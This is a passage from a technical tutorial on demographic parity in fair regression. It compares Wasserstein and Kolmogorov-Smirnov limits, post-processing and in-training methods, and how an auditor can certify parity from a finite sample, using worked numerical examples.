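In each line, the two weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so each adjusted slope is a weighted average of the original slopes. If the original densities are at most C, both original slopes are at least 1/C, and so are the adjusted slopes.

Wang and colleagues use a similar comparison to prove that the adjusted curves never decrease. They assume that the density of the original predictions has an upper bound, but they do not address whether the adjusted predictions keep that bound. The guarantee is therefore an inference from their formulas. If neither original density exceeds C, an exact solution with a W1 limit of ε has a KS distance of at most √(C · ε). With C = 2 and ε = 0.05, this maximum is 0.316, compared with an actual KS distance of 0.202.

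The inference also tells a developer which distance to limit when the real goal is a small KS distance. To guarantee a KS distance of at most 0.1 in the running example using only C = 2, the options are:

| Limit | Added squared error | Actual KS |
|---|---|---|
| W1 ≤ 0.005 | 0.0029 | 0.064 |
| W2 ≤ 0.0158 | 0.0025 | 0.045 |
| W∞ ≤ 0.05 | 0.0014 | 0.083 |

The W1 limit loses 87% as much accuracy as exact parity does, and the W∞ limit loses 42% as much. The W1 figure is higher because the conversion from W1 has to allow for a worst case that is far from this model. A developer who can compute the KS distance of each adjusted model could choose a looser limit in all three cases.

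### Three or more groups

With more than two groups, no single gap describes every pair. Wang and colleagues prove that the best solution under squared error is still unique and preserves the weighted average at every rank. The average is preserved because adding the same amount to every group's predictions leaves all pairwise distances unchanged, so no such shift can reduce the error of the best solution.

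The W∞ problem can still be solved separately at each rank. The groups' predictions at a rank must all fit into an interval of width ε, so solving the problem means choosing the interval and moving any prediction outside it to the nearest end. Suppose three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the population, and their predictions at some rank are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With ε = 0.3, the best interval runs from 0.286 to 0.586. The largest group's prediction rises by 0.086, the smallest group's falls by 0.214, and the middle group's stays the same.

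For W1 and W2, each pair of groups has one limit covering all ranks, and nobody knows in advance which pairs will reach theirs, so the problem generally needs a numerical method. A simpler method keeps each group within ε/2 of the original weighted average, which guarantees that no two groups are more than ε apart. Each group then has an explicit rule, but these rules can correct more than necessary and may change the average.

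If no group's density exceeds C, then no density in the exact solution exceeds C either, for any number of groups. Every group's quantile function has slope at least 1/C, so it still never decreases after we subtract u/C. Subtracting this curve from both the original and adjusted quantile functions changes neither the pairwise distances nor the squared changes, so the best solution to the shifted problem is the original best solution minus u/C. By Wang and colleagues' theorem, this shifted solution never decreases. Adding u/C back therefore gives every adjusted quantile function a slope of at least 1/C, which keeps its density at or below C.

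This argument does not cover every numerical approximation. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with three groups, the algorithm fits recorded outcomes, which don't rise steadily with the predictions. It then pools neighbouring ranks to force the adjusted curves into increasing order. The pooling creates flat stretches in the quantile functions, and each flat stretch is an atom. A developer who uses such an algorithm has to check the density of its output before relying on the conversion to KS.

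### Other measures of error

*Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the exact-parity solution from squared error to many other losses. Its main condition is that pairing higher original predictions with higher new ones never gives a larger total loss than pairing them in the opposite order. People then keep their rank order within their group, and at each rank the groups share the prediction that minimizes expected loss, averaged over the groups in proportion to their size.

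Under absolute error, that number is a median instead of a mean. Suppose group A is 70% of the population, and the original predictions at some rank are $40,000 in group A and $50,000 in group B. Squared error gives both people $43,000. If outcomes match the original predictions exactly, absolute error gives both $40,000, so only the minority group's prediction changes. The absolute-error value also depends on the noise. If outcomes are normally distributed around the original predictions, the best shared value is about $40,570 with a standard deviation of $1,000 and about $42,860, close to the squared-error answer, with a standard deviation of $10,000. Feng and colleagues note that this median has no general formula, so a developer needs to know or estimate the noise.

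The weighted average is also the solution for yes/no outcomes under cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities. For count models such as Poisson regression, the solution averages the expected counts, even if the model outputs their logarithms. If two equally large groups have expected claim rates of 0.1 and 0.4 a year at the same rank, the shared rate is 0.25, whereas averaging the logarithms would give 0.2.

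Wang and colleagues combine these losses with a positive tolerance. The problem is convex when the expected loss is convex in the prediction, so any locally best solution is also globally best. Under a W∞ limit, the algorithm can still choose an interval separately at each rank. It may then have to sort the values, which does not increase the distance between the groups.

### Penalties instead of limits

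A developer can also add a penalty for disparity to the squared error. With two groups and a penalty of λ times the squared W2 distance, the best solution multiplies every gap by

p_A p_B / (p_A p_B + λ)

Generali Lince and colleagues credit this solution to Chzhen and Schreuder (2022). It has the same form as the adjustment for a W2 limit, but the two respond differently when the original model changes. With equally large groups, λ = 0.25 halves the W2 distance whether it starts at 0.2 or 0.002. A W2 limit of 0.1 halves the first distance but leaves the second unchanged. A developer who has promised to keep W2 within a fixed tolerance therefore has to choose λ again after retraining the model.

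Generali Lince and colleagues also solve the problem with a penalty on total variation. For each pair of people that the solution matches across the groups, giving both the same prediction adds p_A p_B times the squared difference between their predictions to the error, while leaving the predictions different incurs the penalty λ. The solution therefore merges the predictions when they differ by less than √(λ/(p_A p_B)) and otherwise leaves both unchanged.

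They connect the two penalties to positions in moral philosophy. They call the W2 penalty egalitarian because everyone shares in the correction, and the total variation penalty sufficientarian because it secures equal treatment for as many people as it can and leaves the full disparity in place for the rest. The two penalties do differ in this way, but the difference does not separate Wasserstein distances from other distances. A W1 limit closes small gaps completely, as total variation does, and it also reduces every large one.

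Charpentier and colleagues relax parity differently, requiring it only at chosen cut-offs or quantiles. They object that methods based on optimal transport, the theory behind Wasserstein distances, can be sensitive to extreme values. The W2 rule has this problem because a huge gap at the top 1% of ranks raises W2 and so causes more shrinkage at every other rank. The W∞ rule avoids it by treating each rank separately.

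Their own approach leaves a disparity at other cut-offs. In the running example, 85.7% of the whole population score 0.5 or below. To reach that share in both groups with the least added error, the developer moves the top 14.3% of group A just above 0.5 and lowers everyone in group B between 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.5. This adds only 0.00036 to the error and removes the gap in pass rates at 0.5, but the gap at a cut-off of 0.4 is still about 23 percentage points. The adjustment also creates an atom in each group, just above 0.5 in group A and at 0.5 in group B.

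### Models that cannot use group membership

All these solutions require each person's group, since they begin by finding the person's rank within that group. The law may forbid a model from using that information, or the developer may not have it when the model makes predictions. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, study the most accurate predictor with exact parity in this situation, for two groups and squared error.

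For example, suppose the outcome is 1 for people who pass a test and 0 for those who fail, and the model is given the test result. Groups A and B are the same size. Half of group A and all of group B pass. If the model is also given group membership, the most accurate fair predictor assigns 0.5 to the members of group A who failed and to a randomly chosen half of group B, and 1 to everyone else. Its mean squared error is 0.125.

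If the model can't use group membership, it has to treat everyone who passed alike. Everyone in group B passed, while group A is an even mixture of people who passed and people who failed. The two groups' predictions can therefore have the same distribution only if the predictions for people who failed have the same distribution as those for people who passed. The most accurate choice is then to predict the average outcome, 0.75, for everyone, which gives a mean squared error of 0.1875.

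This contradicts an informal claim by Zhao that, without noise, parity reduces accuracy more when a model can use group membership. Zhao reasons that group-aware and group-blind models have the same options once parity applies, but in the example only the group-aware model can give people who passed different predictions depending on their group. Without the parity constraint, both models predict perfectly, and parity reduces the group-blind model's accuracy more. The claim does hold in some cases, such as when the features contain no information about group membership. A group-blind model then already satisfies parity and loses no accuracy.

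Divol and Gaucher show that the best group-blind predictor depends on two numbers for each person, the original prediction h and a measure of how strongly the features indicate one group:

t = P(A | features)/p_A − P(B | features)/p_B

People with t = 0 keep their original prediction. The solution matches people with positive t to people with negative t and gives both members of a pair the same value:

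(|t₂| · h₁ + |t₁| · h₂) / (|t₁| + |t₂|)

The prediction moves further for the person whose features reveal more about their group. In the test example, t is 2 for people who failed and −2/3 for people who passed, so the shared value is (2/3 × 0 + 2 × 1)/(8/3) = 0.75, as before. The best matching has no explicit formula and usually has to be computed numerically.

The model therefore uses an estimate of the information it is not allowed to use. Two applicants with the same expected salary can receive different predictions because one's CV is more typical of group A. Divol and Gaucher warn that features irrelevant to the outcome can affect predictions in this way.

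They also prove that a group-blind predictor with exact parity cannot preserve the original model's ranking of people within each group, unless that model already satisfied parity. The theorem assumes that the features never reveal a person's group with certainty. If a predictor did preserve the rankings, its output would be an increasing function of the original predictions, and the function would be the same for both groups because the features do not identify the group. But applying the same increasing function to both groups leaves the KS distance between them unchanged, so it cannot produce parity. Some members of the disadvantaged group can therefore fall behind others in their own group who had lower original predictions.

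Generali Lince and colleagues report that guessing each person's group and then applying the group-aware formula generally fails to achieve parity. In the test example, the best guess is group A for everyone who failed and group B for everyone who passed. The formula then gives 0.5 to everyone who failed and to a randomly chosen half of those who passed, and 1 to the rest. 50% of group B but only 25% of group A receive a 1, because the rule treats the members of group A who passed as if they belonged to group B.

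Their own method extends the group-blind solution to penalties. With a squared W2 penalty of weight λ, each member of a matched pair moves a fraction λs/(1 + λs) of the way to the shared value, where s = |t₁| + |t₂|. When the model knows the groups, s is the same for every pair, so the formula reduces to uniform shrinkage. When the model doesn't know the groups, pairs whose features only weakly predict their groups move a smaller fraction of the way. The penalty applies to an upper bound on the squared W2 distance between the groups, so the actual distance can be smaller. The slope argument for the density ceiling does not apply here, because the new predictions are no longer a function of rank within a known group.

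## Learning under a Kolmogorov-Smirnov limit

A KS limit constrains the gap between groups at every possible cut-off, and a numerical score has infinitely many cut-offs, whereas a Wasserstein limit is a single constraint for each pair of groups. Checking a finished model against a KS limit is still simple, because sorting its scores is enough to find the largest gap. But a training method has to keep every gap within the tolerance while it searches for an accurate model.

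Averaging models can also break parity. Suppose each group has two members, and a model scores one member of each group 0 and the other 1. A second model swaps the scores in group A and leaves group B alone. Both models satisfy exact parity. If we average their predictions, both members of group A get 0.5 while group B still has 0 and 1, so the KS distance between the groups is 0.5. A problem is *non-convex* if averaging two acceptable solutions can give an unacceptable one. A search can then get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Feng and colleagues note that the parity constraint typically makes the problem non-convex when a developer applies it to data.

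Choosing between the models at random avoids the difficulty. If a coin toss for each person decides which model makes the prediction, a group's pass rate at any cut-off is the average of its pass rates under the two models. The gaps in pass rates average in the same way, so the random mixture's KS distance is at most the average of the two models' KS distances. Agarwal and colleagues therefore search for the best *randomised predictor*, a set of models each with a probability of being used.

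### From one number to many yes/no answers

Their algorithm first rounds every prediction down to a grid of N equally spaced values. A cut-off between two grid values then passes the same people as the next grid value up, so only N cut-offs need checking.

Rounding makes predictions somewhat less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the loss changes by at most one unit per unit of change in the prediction or the outcome, and they state that rounding increases the loss by at most 1/N. By their own estimates, the increase can reach 2/N, because the approximation affects both predictors they compare. In practice it is usually far smaller. With N = 40, the value in their experiments, rounding accurate scores down adds about 0.0001 to half the squared error.

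The next step replaces the regression loss with a cost for each cut-off. On a grid of tenths, a prediction of 0.6 passes the cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.6 and fails the rest, so predicting a number amounts to answering ten yes/no questions. The cost of passing cut-off z for someone with outcome y is

c(y, z) = N · (loss at z + 1/(2N) − loss at z − 1/(2N))

For half the squared error, the penalty for passing cut-off z when the outcome is y is z − y. If the outcome is 0.6, passing the cut-off at 0.4 has a penalty of −0.2, which is a benefit, and passing the one at 0.9 has a penalty of 0.3. A prediction's loss is the sum of the penalties for the cut-offs it passes, divided by N, apart from a constant that does not depend on the model. Regression under a KS limit therefore becomes classification with a limit on the gap in pass rates at each of N cut-offs.

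### A game between models and prices

The algorithm solves this classification problem as a game between two players. One player fits a model. The other sets a penalty weight for each constraint, with the total capped at T, and raises the weights of the constraints that the models violate.

Suppose the two groups are equally large and too few members of group A pass the cut-off at 0.5. The Lagrange multiplier then lowers the loss from passing it for everyone in group A and raises that loss by the same amount for everyone in group B. Take a grid in tenths and an amount of 0.2. For someone in group A with an outcome of 0.4, the lowest-loss prediction rises to 0.5, because passing that cut-off now changes the loss by 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. For someone in group A with an outcome of 0.3, the prediction stays at 0.3, because passing 0.5 now adds nothing to the loss but also requires passing 0.4, which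 adds 0.1. In group B, the predictions for outcomes of 0.5 and 0.6 fall to 0.4, while the prediction for an outcome of 0.7 stays at 0.7. The multiplier therefore changes predictions only for people whose outcomes are close to the cut-off.

In each round, the first player fits the model with the lowest total loss under the current penalty weights, and the second player updates the weights. The algorithm stops when neither player could improve the average result so far by more than a small amount ν. It returns all the fitted models, with equal probabilities.

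### What the algorithm guarantees

On the training data, the learned predictor's loss is within 2ν of that of the best randomised predictor that meets the limit. At every cut-off, the gap between a group's pass rate and the whole population's exceeds the group's tolerance by at most (2 + 2ν)/T. For new people from the same population, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the excess loss and the excess violation both shrink as the sample size n grows, at best roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The training data must include each person's group, but the predictor does not use it as an input. The explicit Wasserstein solutions based on ranks within each group also require it at prediction time.

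The bound on running time is much less reassuring. With G groups, the number of rounds is at most

16 · T² · log(2GN + 1) / ν²

For two groups, 40 cut-offs, an excess violation of 0.02 and ν = 0.01, this comes to about 8 billion rounds. The algorithm checks in every round whether it has finished, so it can stop much sooner, but the proof does not guarantee that it will.

The guarantee applies to the mixture, and a single model in it can violate the limit badly. Suppose one model gives everyone in group A 0.4 and everyone in group B 0.5, and a second model does the reverse. The KS distance between the groups is 1 under each model. If a developer tosses a coin for each person to choose the model, everyone has an equal chance of getting 0.4 or 0.5, so the distance is 0. If the developer tosses one coin and uses the chosen model for everyone, the distance is 1. However, separate tosses can give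 two identical applicants different scores.

The KS guarantee is direct. It could not have come from a Wasserstein limit and a density ceiling, because the rounded scores are all atoms and no ceiling holds. The grid does give a weak bound. Any gap between the CDFs lasts for a width of at least 1/N, so KS is at most N · W1. With N = 40, guaranteeing a KS distance of at most 0.05 this way would require W1 to be at most 0.00125, and a finer grid would require an even smaller W1. The earlier bound in the other direction, W1 ≤ L · KS, still applies.

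### The least-squares shortcut

Each round of training fits a model under the current Lagrange multipliers, using one training example for each person and cut-off. With 10,000 people and 40 cut-offs, that is 400,000 examples. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a faster version that needs only one example per person. It finds the prediction with the lowest penalized loss for each person under the same multipliers, as in the example above, and uses these predictions as targets for ordinary least-squares regression. On 1,000 law-school records, fitting a linear model once took 3.5 seconds with this version and 18.9 seconds with the full classification problem.

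The shortcut is a heuristic because it keeps each person's best prediction but changes the penalty for other predictions. In the example, the best prediction for someone in group B with an outcome of 0.6 is 0.4. Predicting 0.6 instead should add a penalty of only 0.01, but least squares adds 0.02, half the squared distance between the two predictions. The guarantees assume that the first player always finds the best model, and they do not cover the shortcut. Even the full version was approximate in the experiments, where it minimised a smoother substitute for the classification error.

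Two papers apply similar ideas to an already trained model. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) assigns each person a probability for every value on a grid. Parity then becomes a finite number of linear constraints on those probabilities. A finer grid allows more accurate predictions but adds constraints. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) treats approximate parity as a generalised barycenter problem. When scores take finitely many values, a linear programme can solve the exact-parity version, but its size grows exponentially with the number of groups.

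### The limit in terms of ranks

When the model may use group membership, quantile functions give a simpler description of the KS limit. KS is at most ε exactly when, for every rank u from 0 to 1 − ε,

Q_A(u) ≤ Q_B(u + ε) and Q_B(u) ≤ Q_A(u + ε)

To see why, suppose the KS limit holds, and let z = Q_B(u + ε). At least a share u + ε of group B scores at most z, so at least a share u of group A does too, and therefore Q_A(u) ≤ z. Conversely, suppose the first inequality holds, and for any score z, let v be the share of group B that scores at most z. If v is at most ε, group B's CDF cannot exceed group A's by more than ε at z. If v is larger, then Q_A(v − ε) ≤ Q_B(v) ≤ z, so at least a share v − ε of group A scores at most z. The same argument with the groups swapped covers the second inequality.

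Both inequalities are linear in the quantile functions. If two pairs of curves satisfy them, so does any weighted average of the pairs, which makes the problem convex for squared error. Wang and colleagues use quantile functions for the same reason under a Wasserstein limit. Their limit compares people at the same rank, while a KS limit compares people whose ranks differ by ε.

When group B is ahead at every rank, only the second inequality can require a change, and the best solution has an explicit form. We match each person at rank u in group B with the person at rank u + ε in group A. If the person in group B has the higher score, both get the average of their two scores, weighted by the groups' population shares. Everyone else keeps their original score.

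In the running example with equally large groups and ε = 0.1, group B's scores stay the same up to rank 0.25 and become 0.6u + 0.025 between ranks 0.25 and 0.9. Group A's scores stay the same up to rank 0.35 and become 0.6u − 0.035 above it, so the top score is 0.565. The added squared error is (0.2 − 0.7ε)³/2.4, or 0.0009, compared with 0.0014 for the W∞ limit that guaranteed the same KS distance through the density ceiling. A developer who wants a small KS distance therefore adds less error here by limiting it directly.

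The top 10% of group B keep their original scores, from 0.63 to 0.70, because the inequality Q_B(u) ≤ Q_A(u + ε) applies only up to rank 1 − ε. The limit does not cap group B's scores above that rank, and it also sets no minimum for the lowest share ε of group A. If these scores are salaries in units of $100,000, the highest-paid person in group B still earns $13,500 more than the highest-paid person in group A, and a KS limit of 0.1 would allow any larger difference.

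The solution also separates people who were almost equal. Members of group B just below rank 0.9 now score about 0.565, and those just above it score 0.63. Nobody in either group scores between these two values.

### Substitutes for gradient training

Neural networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes a model's parameters by a small step in the direction that reduces the objective fastest. The KS distance on a dataset depends only on the order of the predictions, which a very small step usually leaves unchanged. Its gradient is therefore usually zero, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. When two predictions change places, the KS distance may jump.

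*Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) makes the CDFs differentiable by replacing the jump from fail to pass at each cut-off with a smooth rise. The smoothed CDF is the CDF the predictions would have if random noise were added to them. Smoothing can therefore hide a large Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the groups' actual predictions. For example, if everyone in one group scores 0.50 and everyone in the other scores 0.51, the distance is 1, but the smoothed distance can be close to 0.

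Small batches cause another problem. Training on large datasets uses a few people at a time, and works best when the gradient from a batch is correct on average. Rychener and colleagues prove that when the true distance is zero, a distance computed from samples is too large on average unless everyone gets the same prediction. Suppose a model satisfies exact parity, no single score has positive probability, and a batch contains two people from each group. When the four people are sorted by score, their group labels can appear in six equally likely orders. In two of these, one group is entirely below the other and KS is 1. In the other four, KS is 0.5. The average is 2/3 instead of the true value of 0, and averaging over more batches of this size does not reduce it.

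Rychener and colleagues replace KS with distances that avoid this bias. One is the squared L2 distance between the CDFs:

D = ∫ (F_A(z) − F_B(z))² dz

D also equals the average distance between the scores of two people from different groups, minus half the average distance within group A, minus half the average distance within group B. In the running example, these averages are 0.219, 0.167 and 0.233, so D is 0.019. Each is an average over pairs of people, so we can estimate it without bias from the pairs in a batch, as long as we never pair anyone with themselves.

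The same method works for *maximum mean discrepancies*, a family of distances based on a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two scores are. These distances compare average similarity within groups with average similarity between groups. One choice of kernel gives the squared L2 distance. Unbiased gradient estimates from batches also save time, because computing the gradient from all pairs in a dataset of n people takes on the order of n² operations, which Rychener and colleagues call prohibitive for large datasets.

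Each batch must contain at least two people from each group, so if the initial draw has too few from one group, the method keeps drawing until it has two. These extra draws would distort the average prediction error, because an extended batch always ends with a member of the scarce group. To correct for this, the method gives the scarce group's two members about half the usual weight.

With these corrections and suitable step sizes, gradient descent converges on average to a point where small changes no longer improve the objective. That point may not be the best solution, because the problem is non-convex even for linear models. The method also uses a penalty, so it does not guarantee any particular KS distance.

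### From the L2 distance back to KS

We can bound the squared L2 distance in terms of the other two. The gap between the CDFs is never more than KS, so its square is at most KS times the gap. Integrating gives

D ≤ KS · W1

For a bound in the other direction, suppose both densities are at most C. The region between the CDFs then contains the tent from the earlier proof, with height KS and sides that fall at slope C. Squaring the height of the tent before integrating gives

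D ≥ 2 · KS³/(3C)

and therefore

KS ≤ (3C · D/2)^(1/3)

In the running example, this bound is 0.385, compared with 0.447 for the bound from W1 and a true KS distance of 0.286. Because the bound depends on the cube root of D, a developer has to reduce D to an eighth of its value to halve the guaranteed KS distance. With C = 2, a guarantee of 0.05 requires a D of about 0.00004.

The L2 distance has the same weaknesses as W1. D is only 0.01 when everyone in one group scores 0.50 and everyone in the other scores 0.51, and shrinking the predictions can again reduce the penalty. Limiting D controls W1 more dependably, since on a range of length L, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives W1 ≤ √(L · D) without any condition on the densities.

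### Parity at chosen cut-offs

Charpentier and colleagues require parity only at chosen cut-offs and propose several versions of this rule. In one, the developer also sets the share of each group that must score at or below each cut-off. Another requires only that each group's share match the population's, without setting that share in advance.

The best predictor on a grid again combines squared change with penalties. For each person, it chooses the grid value with the smallest total of two terms. The first is the squared change from the original prediction, weighted by the group's population share. The second is the sum of group-specific penalties, one for each chosen cut-off that the value does not exceed. Finding the penalties is a convex problem that requires people's features and groups but not their outcomes. If the developer chooses every grid value as a cut-off, the result is full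 parity on the grid.

Prescribing the shares also limits the KS distance. If 25% of each group score at most 0.15 and 50% score at most 0.30, both CDFs lie between 0.25 and 0.5 at every cut-off between 0.15 and 0.30, so they differ by at most 0.25 there. In general, the KS distance is at most the largest difference between neighbouring prescribed shares, counting 0 and 1 as prescribed shares.

This limit can be weak, as the running example shows. Suppose we require 25%, 50% and 75% of each group to score at most 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 respectively, and make the smallest changes that achieve this. Nobody in group A then scores above 0.5, but the top quarter of group B keep their original scores, which start at 0.525. At a cut-off of 0.51, 25% of group B and nobody in group A pass. Although the groups match at all three quartiles, the KS distance has fallen only from 0.286 to 0.25.

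Charpentier and colleagues warn that poorly chosen targets may hide disparities elsewhere in the distribution or allow superficial compliance. They recommend reporting the chosen cut-offs, testing alternatives and checking the tails separately. An organisation that controls its own cut-offs and rarely changes them can use this approach with little risk, but a company that sells scores to many lenders cannot know which cut-offs to choose.

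### Parity only in the tail

In *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026) require parity at every cut-off from a chosen score upwards. Their example is a hospital that uses predicted risk to decide which patients need intensive monitoring, where fairness matters most among patients with high scores. The developer sets the threshold t and the share p of each group that should score at or below it.

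The best solution for squared error has a simple form in terms of ranks:

- Up to rank p, people keep their original score, or get t if their score was higher.
- Above rank p, people get the weighted average of the groups' scores at their rank, or t if the average is lower.

In the second case, people with a prediction of exactly t would count as at the threshold, not above it. The method therefore predicts slightly more than t for them, so its error can approach the best possible value but not reach it.

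With t = 0.3 and p = 0.5 in the running example, everyone in the top half of each group gets 0.6u, as under exact parity. The bottom half of group A keeps its scores, which go up to 0.25, so nobody in that group scores between 0.25 and 0.3. About 7% of group B had scores above 0.3 at ranks below 0.5, and they all get 0.3. In a simulation, Le Nhat and colleagues find the same kind of gap in one group and pile-up in the other.

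| Rule in the running example | Added squared error | KS | Cut-offs with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS ≤ 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.100 | 0.175 to 0.63 |
| Parity at three cut-offs | 0.0003 | 0.250 | 0.5 to 0.525 |
| Parity from 0.3 upwards | 0.0029 | 0.143 | 0.25 |
| Exact parity | 0.0033 | 0 | None |

Tail parity increases the error almost as much as exact parity does here because the groups differ most at the top, which is the part tail parity corrects. Its advantage over exact parity would be larger if most of the disparity were below the threshold. Le Nhat and colleagues also propose a version that chooses p to minimise the error, but in this example it would reduce the error by less than 1%.

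Tail parity adds error, but it gives protection that a KS limit lacks. Under the KS limit of 0.1, a cut-off of 0.6 passes 10% of group B and nobody in group A, which violates the four-fifths rule. Under tail parity, the two groups have equal pass rates at every cut-off from 0.3 upwards. An employer who hires only the top few percent of applicants therefore has good reason to prefer tail parity.

As long as a share p of each group falls below the threshold, the groups' distributions there can differ in any way, so KS can be as large as p. In this example, a lender who lowers the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.25 would see a gap of 14 percentage points, the same as before the correction. Le Nhat and colleagues caution that a badly chosen threshold or share may lead to unintended allocations or mask deeper inequities, and call for expert oversight of any deployment.

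## What a finite sample can certify

So far we have computed each distance as if we knew the score of everyone in each group. An auditor usually has only a test sample, and the sample distance differs by chance from the population distance.

### The KS distance in a sample

To estimate the KS distance, we sort the sampled scores, draw each group's CDF as a staircase and take the largest gap. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the error of each staircase. If we draw n people independently from a group with CDF F, the sample's CDF F_n satisfies

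P(sup over z of |F_n(z) − F(z)| > t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

This guarantee holds for every distribution, with or without atoms, and covers all cut-offs at once. With a sample of 1,000 people, the empirical distribution function stays within 0.043 of the true one at every cut-off with probability at least 95%.

*Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case* (Wei and Dudley, 2011) bounds the KS distance between two samples of n people drawn from the same distribution. If n is at least 458, the probability that this distance exceeds t is at most 2 · exp(−nt²). For 1,000 people per group, the bound equals 5% at t = 0.061, so an auditor who finds a larger distance can reject exact parity at the 5% level. For a single cut-off chosen in advance, the threshold would be at most about 0.044, so checking every cut-off makes the test only somewhat less sensitive.

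The smaller group largely determines the threshold. With 100 people in one group and 1,900 in the other, it rises to 0.139, even though the total sample size is the same. For unequal groups, Wei and Dudley confirmed the bound by computer for many smaller sample sizes and conjectured that it holds with only a few exceptions.

A sample KS distance below 0.061 does not show that the model satisfies parity. To certify a tolerance, an auditor needs an upper limit on the population's KS distance that holds even when the groups differ. We can get one by looking at the cut-off where the population's gap is largest. Nobody knows where this cut-off is, but it does not depend on the sample. The sample KS distance is at least the sample's gap at that cut-off, which is a difference between two averages. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, then gives, with 95% confidence,

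KS ≤ sample KS + √(ln(20) · (1/n_A + 1/n_B) / 2)

With 1,000 people per group, the margin is 0.055, so certifying a tolerance of 0.1 requires a sample KS distance of at most 0.045. Even a model with exact parity has an average sample distance of 0.039 and would pass this check only about three times in four. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 30,000 people per group.

The margin applies when the test sample was not used to build or choose the model. If a developer tries 20 models and reports the one with the smallest sample distance, the margin has to hold for all 20, which raises it to 0.077.

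### The W1 distance in a sample

The sample W1 distance is the area between the two staircases. We can bound the population's W1 in the same way. The utility functions behind W1 vary by at most L over a range of length L, whereas the step functions behind KS vary by 1. With 95% confidence,

W1 ≤ sample W1 + L · √(ln(20) · (1/n_A + 1/n_B) / 2)

The margin again shrinks like 1/√n, but it is now in the same units as the predictions. For salaries between $0 and $100,000 and 1,000 people per group, it is about $5,500.

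This margin allows for scores at both ends of the range. If the scores are less spread out, a large-sample approximation based on their standard deviations gives a smaller margin. In the running example, it is about 0.013, compared with 0.055 from the formula for scores between 0 and 1.

Unless predictions have a fixed range, no finite sample can give an upper limit on W1 that holds for every distribution. Suppose an insurer quotes 1 in 10,000 members of one group $1 million more than everyone else. W1 is $100, but a sample of 1,000 people from that group misses all of these customers 90% of the time. If the extra charge were $1 billion, W1 would be $100,000, but most samples would look exactly the same.

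Heavy tails can also slow the convergence. At a cut-off z, the error of a group's staircase has a standard deviation of √(F(z)(1 − F(z))/n). The average area between the staircase and the true CDF is therefore at most

(1/√n) · ∫ √(F(z)(1 − F(z))) dz

If predictions lie in a range of length L, the integral is at most L/2. If the share of people with predictions above x falls like 1/x^q, the integral is finite only for q above 2. For q between 1 and 2, the error shrinks like n^(−(1 − 1/q)), which is n^(−1/3) when q is 1.5.

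### What the density inequality costs

An auditor could also estimate W1 and convert the result to a KS limit. If both densities are at most C, then KS ≤ √(C · W1), so when W1 is close to zero, a margin of order 1/√n in W1 becomes a margin of order n^(−1/4) in KS. The table compares the two methods for scores between 0 and 1 with C = 2, in the best case, where the sample distance is zero.

| People per group | KS limit, measured directly | KS limit, through W1 |
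|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.331 |
| 100,000 | 0.0055 | 0.105 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00055 | 0.033 |

With 100 times as much data, the direct limit on KS distance shrinks by a factor of 10, but the limit converted from W1 shrinks by a factor of only about 3.2. Certifying a KS distance of 0.05 takes about 1,200 people per group directly and about 1.9 million through W1.

Far from parity, the square root is less steep, and the sampling error in the converted limit again shrinks like 1/√n. But the limit does not converge to the true KS distance. In the running example, it tends to 0.447 as the sample grows, while the true distance is 0.286.

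The auditor also has to know C, an upper limit on the density, and no sample can establish one without further assumptions. A thousand different scores could come from a smooth distribution or from one with a million extremely narrow spikes. The auditor can use data to check the weaker condition from earlier, that any interval of width h holds at most a share C · h + δ of the group. But with 1,000 people, the DKW inequality allows an error of 0.043 at each end of an interval, so it can only confirm the condition for δ of at least 0.086. That allowance is already larger than the margin of error for measuring KS directly, so direct measurement is the better way to certify a KS limit.

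### A parity guarantee for any data

Chzhen and colleagues prove a KS guarantee for a method that aims at a Wasserstein barycenter. The method starts with a base model and a separate sample of people from each group, whose outcomes it does not need. It then works as follows:

1. Add a tiny random amount to every base score and split each group's sample in half.
2. For a new person, add noise to the base score and find its rank among the scores in one half of that person's group.
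3. Look up the score at that rank in the other half of every group's sample.
4. Predict the average of these scores, weighted by the groups' population shares.

Because the new person and the people in the sample come from the same group, and the noise rules out ties, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the order. If the first half contains four people, the new person is equally likely to take any of five places. This is true for any base model and any distribution of scores. The final prediction depends on the person only through their rank, so the groups' predictions can differ only as much as their estimated ranks do.

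Let N be the size of the smaller group's sample. If we average each group's prediction distribution over all the samples a developer could have drawn, the KS distance between the two averaged distributions is at most 2/(N + 2), and it is zero if the samples are equally large. The split matters here because it keeps the ranks independent of the scores that the method looks up.

A developer uses only one sample, though, and its errors affect everyone who receives a prediction. Here, Chzhen and colleagues prove that the expected KS distance is at most 6/√(N + 1), or 0.19 for N = 1,000. They count each group's ranking error twice in the proof, and counting it once lowers the bound to 2 · √(π/N), or 0.112. For two large samples of equal size, the actual expected distance is about 1.74/√N, or 0.055.

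The density inequality could not have produced this guarantee, because once the sample is fixed, the method's predictions are all atoms.

The noise is tiny but can have a large effect on individuals. Suppose two groups are equally large, and the base model gives everyone in group A a score of 0.50, while group B's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.7. Without noise, everyone in group A would have the top rank and receive 0.60, while group B's predictions would range from 0.25 to 0.60, so the KS distance would be close to 1. With noise, group A's members receive random ranks, which spread their predictions over the same range as group B's. The method achieves approximate parity, but two identical members of group A can receive predictions up to 0.35 apart.

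In *Fair Regression via Plug-In Estimator and Recalibration*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues prove a similar result for total variation, which is at least as large as KS. Their method predicts values on a grid and requires base scores without atoms. The bound grows with the square root of the number of grid values, because total variation adds up errors at separate values. With the grid size they recommend, it shrinks like N^(−3/8), while the KS guarantee needs no grid and shrinks like N^(−1/2).

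### What accuracy requires

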